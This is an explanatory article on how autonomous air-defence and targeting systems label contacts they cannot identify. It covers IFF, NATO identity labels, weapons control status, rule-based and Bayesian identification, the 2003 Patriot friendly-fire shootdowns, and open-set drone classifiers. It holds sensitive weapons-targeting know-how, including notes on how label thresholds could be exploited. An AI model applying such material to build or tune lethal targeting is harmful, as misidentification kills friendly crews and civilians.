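# How autonomous targeting systems should label contacts they cannot yet identify

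## Contacts, identity labels and the order to fire

An autonomous targeting system is a weapon system whose software can pick targets out of sensor data and, in some versions, fire on them without a person's order. Air defence relies heavily on automation because missiles and drones can arrive faster than a crew can study each one. Radar detects an object well before anyone knows what it is, so the system has to give it a provisional label, and standing orders base permission to fire on that label. If the label is wrong, the system or its crew can shoot down an airliner or a friendly jet, or let a missile through. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how the system should treat an object when the evidence does not show what it is.

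### From detection to firing

Suppose a radar beside an airfield picks up an approaching aircraft. At first there is only a contact, an object of unknown type at some location. As more radar returns arrive, the software joins those that fit a single moving object into a track, a running record of position, speed and course. The only decision so far is that these returns come from the same object.

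The next step is identification. *JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' joint doctrine on countering air and missile threats, uses the word for both the process of working out whether a contact is friendly or hostile and the resulting label. The doctrine describes an "ID matrix", a logic tree that sorts each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, unknown or neutral and follows it for as long as it stays in the area. A separate calculation determines how evidence moves a track through such a tree.

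Assigning an identity label to a contact does not authorise anyone to fire on it. *JP 3-01* distinguishes three authorities. Identification authority allows its holder to assign the label. Commit authority allows a commander to prepare, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to track the aircraft. Engagement authority allows the decision to shoot. Even when one headquarters holds both commit and engagement authority, the doctrine treats the decision to engage as separate. The order then takes a standard form. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and also to stop any missiles in flight, if technically possible.

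People at very different levels of command can make these decisions. Under *JP 3-01*, the authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector air defence commander or someone higher. For ballistic missiles it goes down to the missile battery, and for cruise missiles and drones to the smallest short-range units. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), allows similar delegation for air threats generally once a battle intensifies. Even the leader of a single Avenger team, which operates a vehicle-mounted short-range missile launcher, may then receive the authority. The manual describes an environment with little time to act, congested airspace and ambiguous air pictures. Decisions move to lower levels as the available time shrinks, and handing them to software extends that delegation.

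### The identity labels

Most of the shared vocabulary comes from a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) applies the agreement's definitions to American displays. That edition is no longer current, but its definitions show how the labels relate to each other.

| Label | Meaning | Colour on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The track has not yet been through identification | Yellow |
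| Unknown | The track has been through evaluation, which did not identify it | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend | Cyan |
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
| Neutral | The signs are that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
| Suspect | It is potentially hostile, going by its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality | Red |
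| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat | Red |

Pending and unknown share a colour, and people easily confuse them. A contact is pending until a person or program has evaluated it, and becomes unknown only if that evaluation fails to identify it. The aircraft approaching the airfield may be pending for a few seconds and then prove easy to identify as a friend. A system that treats it as unknown during those seconds is treating checks it has not run as if they had been inconclusive. The opposite mistake is to leave a track in pending after the checks have run, which hides that the easily obtained evidence has already been used.

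The default for contacts that the system cannot identify should therefore apply only to unknown tracks. If a track is pending, the system should run the identification. In a large raid, time may run out first, so the system also needs a rule for pending tracks, but its log should show that it acted without any evaluation.

None of the seven identity labels is "civilian". *MIL-STD-2525C*, the previous edition of the American standard, marks civilian status with an optional purple fill on the symbol, and a civilian aircraft can be friend, neutral, unknown or hostile. An aircraft that obeys air traffic control or follows a recognised traffic pattern can still be suspect, and the vocabulary's term for such a track is "zombie". A default of neutral is therefore a judgement about which side the contact is on, not a finding that there are civilians aboard.

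The meaning of "hostile" has also changed. NATO's *Military Symbols for Land Based Systems* (1998) reserved it for "a contact positively identified as enemy". By 2014 the Department of Defense required only signs that the track was a threat. It added that the label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage," so software that treats "hostile" as an order to fire contradicts the doctrine. Under *JP 3-01*, the joint force commander approves the criteria for each label and can send out revisions during a campaign, including changes to what "hostile" means.

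### What a silent transponder means

The best-known source of evidence is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A radar site, ship or fighter sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer. The codes change on a schedule. NATO now treats Mode 5, the newest military version, as a standard for entering a theatre of operations, according to the list of changes in its airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*.

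A valid answer is good evidence of a friend, because an enemy would need both the equipment and the current codes to fake one. The lack of an answer tells much less. Enemies do not answer, but neither do many others, for ordinary reasons:

- The crew loaded the wrong codes, or the codes have changed since.
- The transponder has failed. *JP 3-01* tells planners to prepare procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves.
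- The crew switched it off under orders. Airspace plans lay down where and how aircraft turn IFF on and off.
- The aircraft never had one. Many small drones in US and allied service lack IFF, and *JP 3-01* warns that they can be similar or identical to the enemy's.
- The aircraft is neutral or civilian and has no reason to carry friendly military codes.

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in an apparent friendly-fire incident. All the crews survived. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Press reports then quoted unnamed officials as saying that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, soon after Iranian drones entered the country's airspace. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted that both types of aircraft carry IFF and suggested wrong codes or a malfunction as a possible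 first cause. This was informed speculation, as the incident was still under investigation. Whatever the investigators conclude, the article is right that a missing IFF reply is not a sufficient reason to fire, and that standard Western procedure is to go and look at the aircraft when other means of identification fail.

A valid reply can also mislead if a system applies it to aircraft other than the one that sent it. *JP 3-01* describes "formation assessment", in which the label of one aircraft spreads to others flying with it. An enemy following a returning friendly formation may be labeled friendly and so protected from attack, and a friend flying too near an enemy may be labeled hostile.

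Doctrine allows defenders to presume that an aircraft is hostile, but not merely because it fails to respond. Under what *JP 3-01* calls procedural identification, an aircraft counts as friendly while it keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times. If it breaks these rules and nobody has positively identified it by other means, the defenders may assume that it is hostile. However, breaking the rules and failing to identify itself can have the same cause. A damaged friendly fighter returning off its planned route with no transponder fails both tests because of the damage, and a program that counts the failures as independent signs will greatly overestimate the probability that the aircraft is hostile.

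Some systems already label contacts automatically, and *JP 3-01* gives the Patriot missile system and ships with the Aegis combat system as examples. It credits automatic identification with reducing workload and saving time when the sky is crowded, but it also lists the risks of mistaken identity, friendly fire, attacks on civilians and "inadvertent protection for the enemy."

### The standing order

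Weapons control status is the standing order that connects labels to firing. *JP 3-01* gives three:

- **Weapons free:** units may fire on any target that nobody has positively identified as friendly under the current rules of engagement.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only on targets identified as hostile under those rules. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

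Setting the labels against the statuses shows how much work the order does.

| Label | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No |
| Assumed friend, neutral, pending, unknown or suspect | Yes, on the bare wording | No | No |
| Hostile | Yes | Yes | Only on order |

Self-defence applies throughout the table. *JP 3-01* notes that a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it under weapons free or weapons tight, whoever launched it. The U.S. Air Force treats self-defence as inherent in every weapon control procedure, though this may or may not extend to defending others. Read literally, the "yes" in the middle row means that weapons free permits firing on even a neutral aircraft, since nobody has positively identified it as a friend. In practice, the rules of engagement narrow that permission, and the law of war adds duties in case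 of doubt.

With those cautions, the middle row shows why it isn't enough to argue about labels alone. Suppose every check has failed to identify the aircraft near the airfield, so it is labeled unknown. On the same evidence, it is a permissible target under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Commanders can also declare a weapons free zone around, for example, a key government site while the surrounding airspace stays weapons tight. The same unknown aircraft then becomes a permissible target when it enters the zone. An engineer may therefore give the software a cautious default label and still build a system that fires on unidentified aircraft, because the order determines whether an unknown may be fired on.

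The two settings can also reach a system by separate routes. US forces generally pass weapons control status by voice and text chat rather than over the tactical data links that carry tracks. A system could therefore have up-to-date tracks but an outdated weapons control status.

### Three defaults

There are three main candidates for the treatment of a contact that stays unidentified. Each is a label together with an instruction.

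Under a default of *hostile*, the system ranks the contact among the threats and assigns a weapon to engage it. Under weapons tight, that label alone makes the contact a permissible target, so whoever holds engagement authority, whether a person or the software, can fire. A friendly or civilian crew has to establish its identity before that happens.

A default of *neutral* takes the contact off the list of targets. The system keeps tracking it but needs new evidence of a threat, such as a dive towards the airfield, to put it back. An attacker therefore gains by staying unidentified. The label protects the contact only if the rules under weapons free prohibit firing on neutrals, which the wording of the order alone does not guarantee.

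*Held pending verification* means that the system withholds fire and uses the remaining time to find out more. It can repeat the IFF interrogation, turn a camera or a second radar on the contact, or ask a person. The name can be confusing because a contact in this state is usually labelled unknown, not pending, since it has already been through the checks. The term also differs from weapons hold, which restrains a whole unit, and from the emergency order to hold fire.

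A system that holds fire also needs an instruction for when a contact is still unverified at the last chance to stop it. Firing at that point applies the hostile default after a delay, and letting the contact go does the same with the neutral default. A specification that contains only "hold until verified" omits this case, which is the hardest one.

### What happens when nobody answers

The same default label has different consequences depending on whether a person or the system decides to fire. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish decision-support systems, which inform or advise people, from autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. A decision-support system's misidentification leads to harm only if a person acts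 on it, whereas an autonomous weapon goes directly from identification to attack.

Their category of autonomous weapons includes both those that a supervisor can override and those that nobody is watching, since neither needs human input to work. Separating the two helps when choosing a default, and gives three degrees of autonomy: systems that recommend, systems that fire unless a person stops them, and systems that fire with nobody supervising.

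If the unknown aircraft described earlier approaches under weapons free while the operator is busy with another screen, a system that only recommends firing will not launch a missile, because nobody accepts its recommendation. A system that fires unless stopped launches when the time to object runs out, and a system that fires alone launches without allowing any time to object. The operator's inattention therefore spares the aircraft only under the first system. If the contact is in fact a cruise missile, that system leaves the airfield undefended, while the other two fire at the missile. Blanchard and Bruun add that the line between advising and attacking can blur in use, and an operator who approves every recommendation out of habit has in effect removed it.

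Military planners faced a similar choice for human air defence crews before they faced it for software. Under what *JP 3-01* calls centralized control, a firing unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track, which keeps the risk to friendly aircraft low. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the unit and intervenes only by exception, which makes the unit more likely to engage a hostile aircraft as soon as it is in range. A third mode, "autonomous operations", applies when a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters, and the term does not refer to software. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility and works from the existing rules, the weapons control status and any earlier directives. If a machine were cut off in the same way, its treatment of an unknown contact would depend on a status that somebody set before the contact appeared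 and that nobody outside could now change.

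## How evidence becomes an identity label

A system can turn evidence into a label in two ways. It can run each track through a list of if-then tests and assign the label for the test the track passes, or it can estimate the probability that the track is hostile and convert that number into a label. In either case, someone has decided in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, although that decision may be outside the rule for unknowns. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that they had already classified as missiles, so no default for unidentified contacts applied.

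### Rules, and the last rule on the list

The US Navy calls its if-then tests "doctrine". *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the technical manuals of warship combat systems, provides for crews to enter doctrine by hand to select and adjust the system's automated reactions. It also requires the manuals to tabulate how long identification typically takes with each source of evidence. The sources include IFF, intelligence reports, receivers that pick up another craft's transmissions, operational orders, and whether a contact obeys an order to manoeuvre.

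*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, publicly describes identification doctrine on a network that includes ships with the Aegis combat system. The network combines radar and IFF measurements from many ships into one shared set of tracks. One unit enters the doctrine at a console, and every other unit applies it. The doctrine's tests use a track's velocity, its position relative to borders and airways, and its IFF replies and codes. Sharing the tests stops two ships from labelling the same aircraft differently, but a badly written test can then put the same wrong label on every ship's display.

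The article lists the inputs rather than the tests themselves. An invented set for the radar beside the airfield might run in this order, with the software stopping at the first match:

1. Valid military IFF reply: friend.
2. On the published return route, at the right height and speed: assumed friend.
3. Inside a civil airway, at an airliner's speed, matching a filed flight plan: neutral.
4. Took off from an enemy airfield: hostile.
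5. No IFF reply, outside every airway, faster than 400 knots and heading for the airfield: suspect.
6. Anything else: unknown.

The last line is the default. If an engineer changes its final word to "hostile", the system will label every contact that the other tests missed as hostile.

The order of the tests also affects the label. The take-off test rests on good evidence. *Who Goes There* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes how long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an enemy aircraft from the moment it leaves the ground. But the software here applies the route test first and stops if the aircraft passes, so it labels an enemy that takes off from its own base and then joins the friendly return route "assumed friend". Moving the take-off test ahead of the route test prevents this error. However, a friendly fighter that has just flown low over the enemy airfield could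 then be mistaken for an enemy, if the radar first detects it there and its climb looks like a take-off.

Fixed limits can also give nearly identical contacts different labels. A silent aircraft heading for the airfield is labelled suspect at 405 knots but unknown at 395, and an attacker who learns the limit can avoid the suspect label by flying slightly slower.

Software can easily treat missing information as a failed test. "No IFF reply" is true of an aircraft that did not answer a query, but also of one that the radar has not yet queried. If the interrogator is broken, it is true of every aircraft in the sky. If nobody has loaded the day's flight plans, every airliner fails the flight-plan test. Each test therefore needs a third possible result, "not tested", and a rule that relies on the lack of a reply should apply only after working equipment has sent the query.

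Finally, the number of contacts that reach the default on the last line depends on how broad the earlier tests are. If the engineer removes the speed limit from the "suspect" test because some drones are slow, many contacts that used to be labeled unknown will be labeled suspect, even though the default is unchanged. A sufficiently broad hostile test will label as hostile most of the contacts that a hostile default would, and a reviewer who reads only the last line will miss this.

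### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

If-then tests treat each piece of evidence as something a track passes or fails. The probabilistic method gives each piece a weight. It uses Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(hostile | evidence) = P(evidence | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". P(hostile) is the prior, the probability that the contact is hostile before the evidence arrives. The rule is easier to use with odds. The updated odds that the contact is hostile are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is from a hostile contact than from a non-hostile one.

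The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of the contacts near the airfield are hostile, so 1,000 contacts include 20 hostile ones and 980 others. Suppose also that hostile aircraft never answer IFF, and that 5% of the others fail to answer for ordinary reasons such as wrong codes or a dead transponder. Then 69 contacts are silent, of which 20 are hostile and 49 are not, so a silent contact has a 29% chance of being hostile. Silence multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 20, but the contact is still probably not hostile because non-hostile contacts are so much more common to begin with.

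If the silent contact then turns onto an attack-like course, which is six times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for any other, the probability that it is hostile rises to 71%. But if the airfield's own IFF interrogator is broken, every contact is silent, so silence has a likelihood ratio of one and doesn't change the probability. That leaves only the course as evidence, and the probability is 11%.

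| Evidence | Odds of hostile to not hostile | Probability hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Silence, with working IFF equipment | 20 to 49 | 29% |
| Silence and an attack-like course, with working IFF equipment | 120 to 49 | 71% |
| Silence and an attack-like course, with broken IFF equipment | 6 to 49 | 11% |

The same blank reply on the screen thus corresponds to either 71% or 11%, depending only on the state of the defender's own equipment. A system that doesn't monitor that equipment can't determine which number applies.

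The result is also sensitive to the assumption that 5% of innocent contacts stay silent. That figure suits airspace with mostly military aircraft that have the right codes. Civilian aircraft don't carry these codes, so the share could be far higher in mixed traffic. At 20%, the silent contact on an attack-like course is only 38% likely to be hostile.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that silence and course are independent, which is false for a damaged fighter like the one described earlier. If silent hostile aircraft are only twice as likely as other silent contacts to fly an attack-like course, the probability that the contact is hostile falls from 71% to 45%.

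The result also depends on the prior. Treating friend, neutral and hostile as equally likely starts every contact at a 33% probability of being hostile. An engineer with no idea how many contacts are hostile may choose this prior because it looks impartial, but with the same evidence as before, it raises the result to 98%. This is close to a hostile default, and it is stored in a settings file where few commanders would look.

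A probability becomes a label only when it is high enough. Farrell (2022) notes in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* that rules of engagement set the confidence an identification needs. If they require 95% for "hostile", the contact at 71% remains unknown and the system treats it according to the default. The probabilistic method therefore still needs a default for contacts whose probabilities fall between the thresholds.

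### Possibilities that nobody listed

Engineers usually apply Bayes' rule by dividing all the probability among a list of possibilities. Farrell, an engineer at the Applied Physics Laboratory, illustrates the danger with an old puzzle about two doctors, which also applies to two sensors. One sensor gives a 99% probability that a contact is an airliner and 1% that it is a missile. The other gives 99% for a fighter and 1% for a missile. The first sensor gives a fighter zero probability and the second gives an airliner zero, so a missile is the only possibility that both allow. The standard calculation then rescales the combined results to add up to 100%, which makes the probability of a missile 100%, although each sensor put it at 1%.

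Farrell's alternative, the transferable belief model, leaves out the rescaling, so it gives the missile 0.01% and puts the other 99.99% on "none of these". When nothing favors any of three possibilities, the model assigns all the belief to the set as a whole without dividing it among them, whereas an equal prior would give each a third.

To act on the model's beliefs, Farrell converts them into ordinary probabilities with a formula that divides out the "none of these" share. In the example, the conversion again gives a missile with 100% certainty. A system that uses the model must therefore check the unassigned share before the conversion and withhold the hostile label if the share is large. Bayesians can address the problem too, by adding "something else" to the list and never setting a probability to exactly zero. But it is hard to say how likely a given radar return is from an object that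 nobody has described, and learned classifiers have the same problem because they work from examples.

Sensors may disagree strongly simply because they are observing two different aircraft. Farrell considers an enemy and a civilian aircraft whose tracks cross. Once they separate, the system may no longer be able to determine which is which, and it should attach the combined uncertainty to both. Fresh evidence that one is civilian then implies that the other is the enemy. This deduction is useful when time is short, but it holds only if both original labels were right and no third aircraft has joined them.

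Farrell's method can also assign a broad category when the evidence doesn't support a narrow one. A system might label a track "air" without choosing between a fighter and a missile, a choice that led to three deaths in 2003.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado strike aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a US Army Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, instantly killing both crew members. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* (2003) named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

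The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's transmissions, appeared on their screen, coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

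Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a missing IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria by following the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft as it began its descent towards its base. The inquiry board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

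A missing reply was already one of the criteria for the label on the crew's screen, so the contact's failure to answer their interrogation was not independent support for that label. A crew that counts both the label and the missing reply is counting the same evidence twice.

Ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it passed. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times and had no reason to suspect a fault. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed, and the board also judged the written instructions misleading.

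The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this isolation might have contributed to the missing codes. It also deprived the crew of the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friend with a broken transponder.

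*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy's 2013 master's thesis at MIT, attributes this to a design fault: the battery relied on a single source of identification, and that source failed. Any automated system that relies on a single source has the same weakness. The crew had neither Mode 1 codes nor a data link, so a power supply failure on the aircraft could determine its label. Either one would have given the crew another chance to identify the aircraft after Mode 4 failed.

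The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the Patriot software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

American and British officials gave different accounts of the cause. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In a statement to Parliament the same day, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said that the immediate cause was the battery misidentifying the aircraft while following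 its self-defence rules, and that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful to a designer because transponders will sometimes fail, and the broad criteria turned an ordinary fault into a hostile label.

### The F/A-18

In his last email home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, described avoiding American Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns, UPI (2003) reported. More than 1,000 aircraft a day were flying over Iraq, along "airborne highways" meant to keep them apart. On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles hit White's F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier, killing him.

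Central Command released a summary of its investigation more than 20 months after the shootdown. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) sets out the sequence. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence headquarters, the Information Coordination Center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and decided that it and the unit it was defending were the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the center ordered two missiles fired.

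In this case, agreement among several people in three places was weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the batteries used the same kind of equipment to look at the same aircraft, and the center had heard from a battery before it reached its own view. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 2% of tracks are missiles and that a battery is twenty times more likely to report a missile when the track is one than when it isn't. One report raises the probability of a missile to 29%, and two independent reports raise it to 89%. If the second battery would make the same errors for the same reasons, its report adds nothing and the probability stays at 29%. Software that combines labels from several units needs a record of where each label came from, or it will count repeated labels as independent evidence.

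Central Command's summary did not explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile, but one account points to the display. A witness named Riggs, who had been in a Patriot command post, told CBS that screens showed incoming ballistic missiles where there was nothing, or where there were friendly aircraft. He said a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. The Register relayed the interview in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. One man's third-hand recollection does not establish what happened on 2 April, but it describes the same kind of error.

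Central Command disciplined nobody in this case either. Unlike in the Tornado case, however, the investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to one press account, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The summary gave no details.

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile, which disabled the battery but injured no one. The Defense Department's advisers later concluded that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

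Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked the Los Angeles Times why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so any aircraft in the sky was almost by definition American or British. This argument about priors is hard to fault, but the batteries were checking whether contacts were missiles, and Iraq was firing missiles. Once a battery labelled a plane as a missile, the absence of Iraqi aircraft no longer protected the pilot.

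### What the inquiries recommended and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. Its full report is classified, but the public summary identifies three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights among some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce several false alarms.

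Another was the lack of a shared air picture. The panel found that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft lacked the links and the ability to match one another's tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Defence planners had tended to assume that these systems exchanged and matched tracks routinely. Links alone don't guarantee understanding, though. When the US cruiser Gettysburg later fired on two friendly jets over the Red Sea, investigators concluded that its captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

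The remaining shortfall was that the system did not suit the war. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The panel accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles among those 41,000 flights, a ratio the panel put at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. Using that ratio as the prior in the invented IFF example lowers the probability that the silent contact on an attack-like course is hostile from 71% to about 3%. The ratio covers a whole month and would be wrong during a missile raid, but it shows how inaccurate settings suited to a raid can be on a quiet day.

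The panel's Defense Science Board summary recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, improving the shared picture, and giving operators more oversight and control through changes to software, displays and training. It did not recommend withdrawing Patriot, which it credited with eight successful interceptions and a probable ninth against missiles that threatened defended areas. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of the system after the 1991 Gulf War, argued in the Los Angeles Times that the military should have stood Patriot down after the first loss of a friendly aircraft. That would probably have saved White, but it would have left those areas without Patriot's protection.

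The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added a challenge-and-reply IFF check of every aircraft after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence summary lists no recommendation to narrow Patriot's criteria, which only the Americans could change. Instead, British liaison officers were to follow up on what the US did.

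These remedies affect different parts of the calculation. Narrower criteria make a "missile" classification stronger evidence of a real missile. Return corridors supply evidence that does not depend on a transponder. Checks after take-off mean that fewer friendly aircraft fail to answer, which makes silence much stronger evidence that a contact is hostile. If the share of innocent contacts that fail to answer falls from 5% to 1%, far fewer crews are in danger, but the silent contact on an attack-like course is 92% likely to be hostile. A friendly crew whose transponder fails after the check is therefore in more danger from such a system than before, unless they have a warning light and another way to identify themselves.

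In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said that the British recommendations "are currently being implemented". Neither public summary describes what the US Army then changed in Patriot's criteria, software or training. Mode 5, the current NATO standard for IFF, was already in development when the Defense Science Board panel received a briefing on it in February 2004. The panel did not ask the Army to stop using automatic labelling, and Patriot still uses it.

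## When a learned classifier meets a type it does not know

People write the if-then tests and choose the probabilities for Bayes' rule, but a learned classifier, usually a neural network, derives its own criteria from labelled examples, such as photographs of vehicles, radar echoes from aircraft or recordings of drones' radio signals. It can use patterns too subtle for anyone to write down as a rule. However, an ordinary classifier can answer only with one of the types in its training data. Researchers call this closed-set classification. If a new model of drone approaches the airfield, the classifier gives it the name of an older model. A vehicle classifier trained only on tanks, army lorries and missile launchers will label a combine harvester as one of those three.

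Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "none of these types" when it meets a new type, meaning one absent from its training data. Even a transport aircraft from the 1940s is new if nobody included it. The better methods reject more than 90% of new types in tests on drone signals, but they do much worse when a new type closely resembles a known one.

### Why the percentages always add up to 100

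Suppose the airfield's classifier was trained on examples of three types: an enemy attack drone, a friendly reconnaissance drone and a civilian survey drone. It gives every contact a raw score for each type, with higher scores for closer matches. A function called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, so the percentages must add up to 100%.

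The scores below are invented. The second contact is a drone that delivers medical supplies, and the training data contain nothing like it.

| Contact | Scores for attack, reconnaissance and survey drone | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 11, 6, 5 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |
| Medical delivery drone | 6, 1, 0 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |

The delivery drone scores only 6 as an attack drone, while a real attack drone scores 11. But its scores for the other two types are lower still, by the same margins as the real attack drone's. Softmax depends only on these margins, so it labels both contacts as attack drones at 99.1%. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe the percentage as a relative score that shows which known type fits best, not whether any of them fits.

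Accepting a label only above a threshold such as 95% would reject a contact that resembles all three types about equally, because each type would get about 33%. It would still accept the wrong label for the delivery drone. Requiring a raw score of at least 8 would prevent the error in this example, but real networks often give high raw scores to new types too.

### Measuring the distance from each known type

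Another approach is to measure how far a contact lies from each known type and reject it if it is too far away. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, do this with drones' radio signals:

1. The software turns the signal into a spectrogram, a picture of how its power varies with time and frequency.
2. A neural network reduces the spectrogram to a list of numbers, which act as coordinates. Training pulls signals from the same type of drone together and pushes different types apart.
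3. For each known type, the software calculates the centre of the training signals and how they spread around it.
4. It measures the distance from the new signal to each centre.
5. It picks the nearest type. If the distance is below that type's threshold, the signal gets that label. Otherwise the software rejects it as unknown.

The distance in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to a difference in directions where the type itself varies a lot:

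d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the position of the new signal, μ is the centre of the known type, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the type's signals vary in each direction. The threshold follows a three-sigma rule, so it equals the average distance of the type's training signals from their centre plus three standard deviations.

With invented figures for the airfield's three types, the calculation might look like this:

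| Known type | Average distance of its own signals | Standard deviation | Threshold | Distance of the new signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Reconnaissance drone | 4.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Survey drone | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The signal is nearest to the attack drone type, but its distance of 7.4 exceeds that type's threshold of 7.0, so the software rejects it. The signal is within the survey drone's looser threshold, but Liu and colleagues' rule checks only the nearest type. A rule that rejects only signals outside every threshold would label the same signal a civilian survey drone. A commander would be unlikely to hear of such a small choice in the code.

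If the distances follow a normal curve, only about one genuine signal in 740 falls more than three standard deviations above the mean. This does not guarantee accuracy, because the calculation uses no new types. The threshold determines how often the system rejects drones it has examples of, but how often it accepts other drones depends on where their signals fall, which nobody can calculate from the known drones.

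Liu and colleagues tested the method on real recordings of 24 types of drone, training on 18 and withholding six. They report that it rejected the withheld drones and classified the known ones accurately, but they show this in a chart and give no overall rejection rate. They tested only one split between known and new types, and they say the normal-curve assumption needs further study in more complex radio conditions.

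### Giving "unknown" a score of its own

OpenMax, a method from 2016, keeps the percentages but adds "unknown" as one more category. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. For each known type, OpenMax averages the raw scores of the training examples that the network classified correctly, and measures how far each example lies from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest of these distances. OpenMax uses the curve to estimate how unusual a new contact's distance would be for a member of that type. The more unusual the distance, the more OpenMax reduces the contact's highest scores. The total amount removed becomes the score for "unknown".

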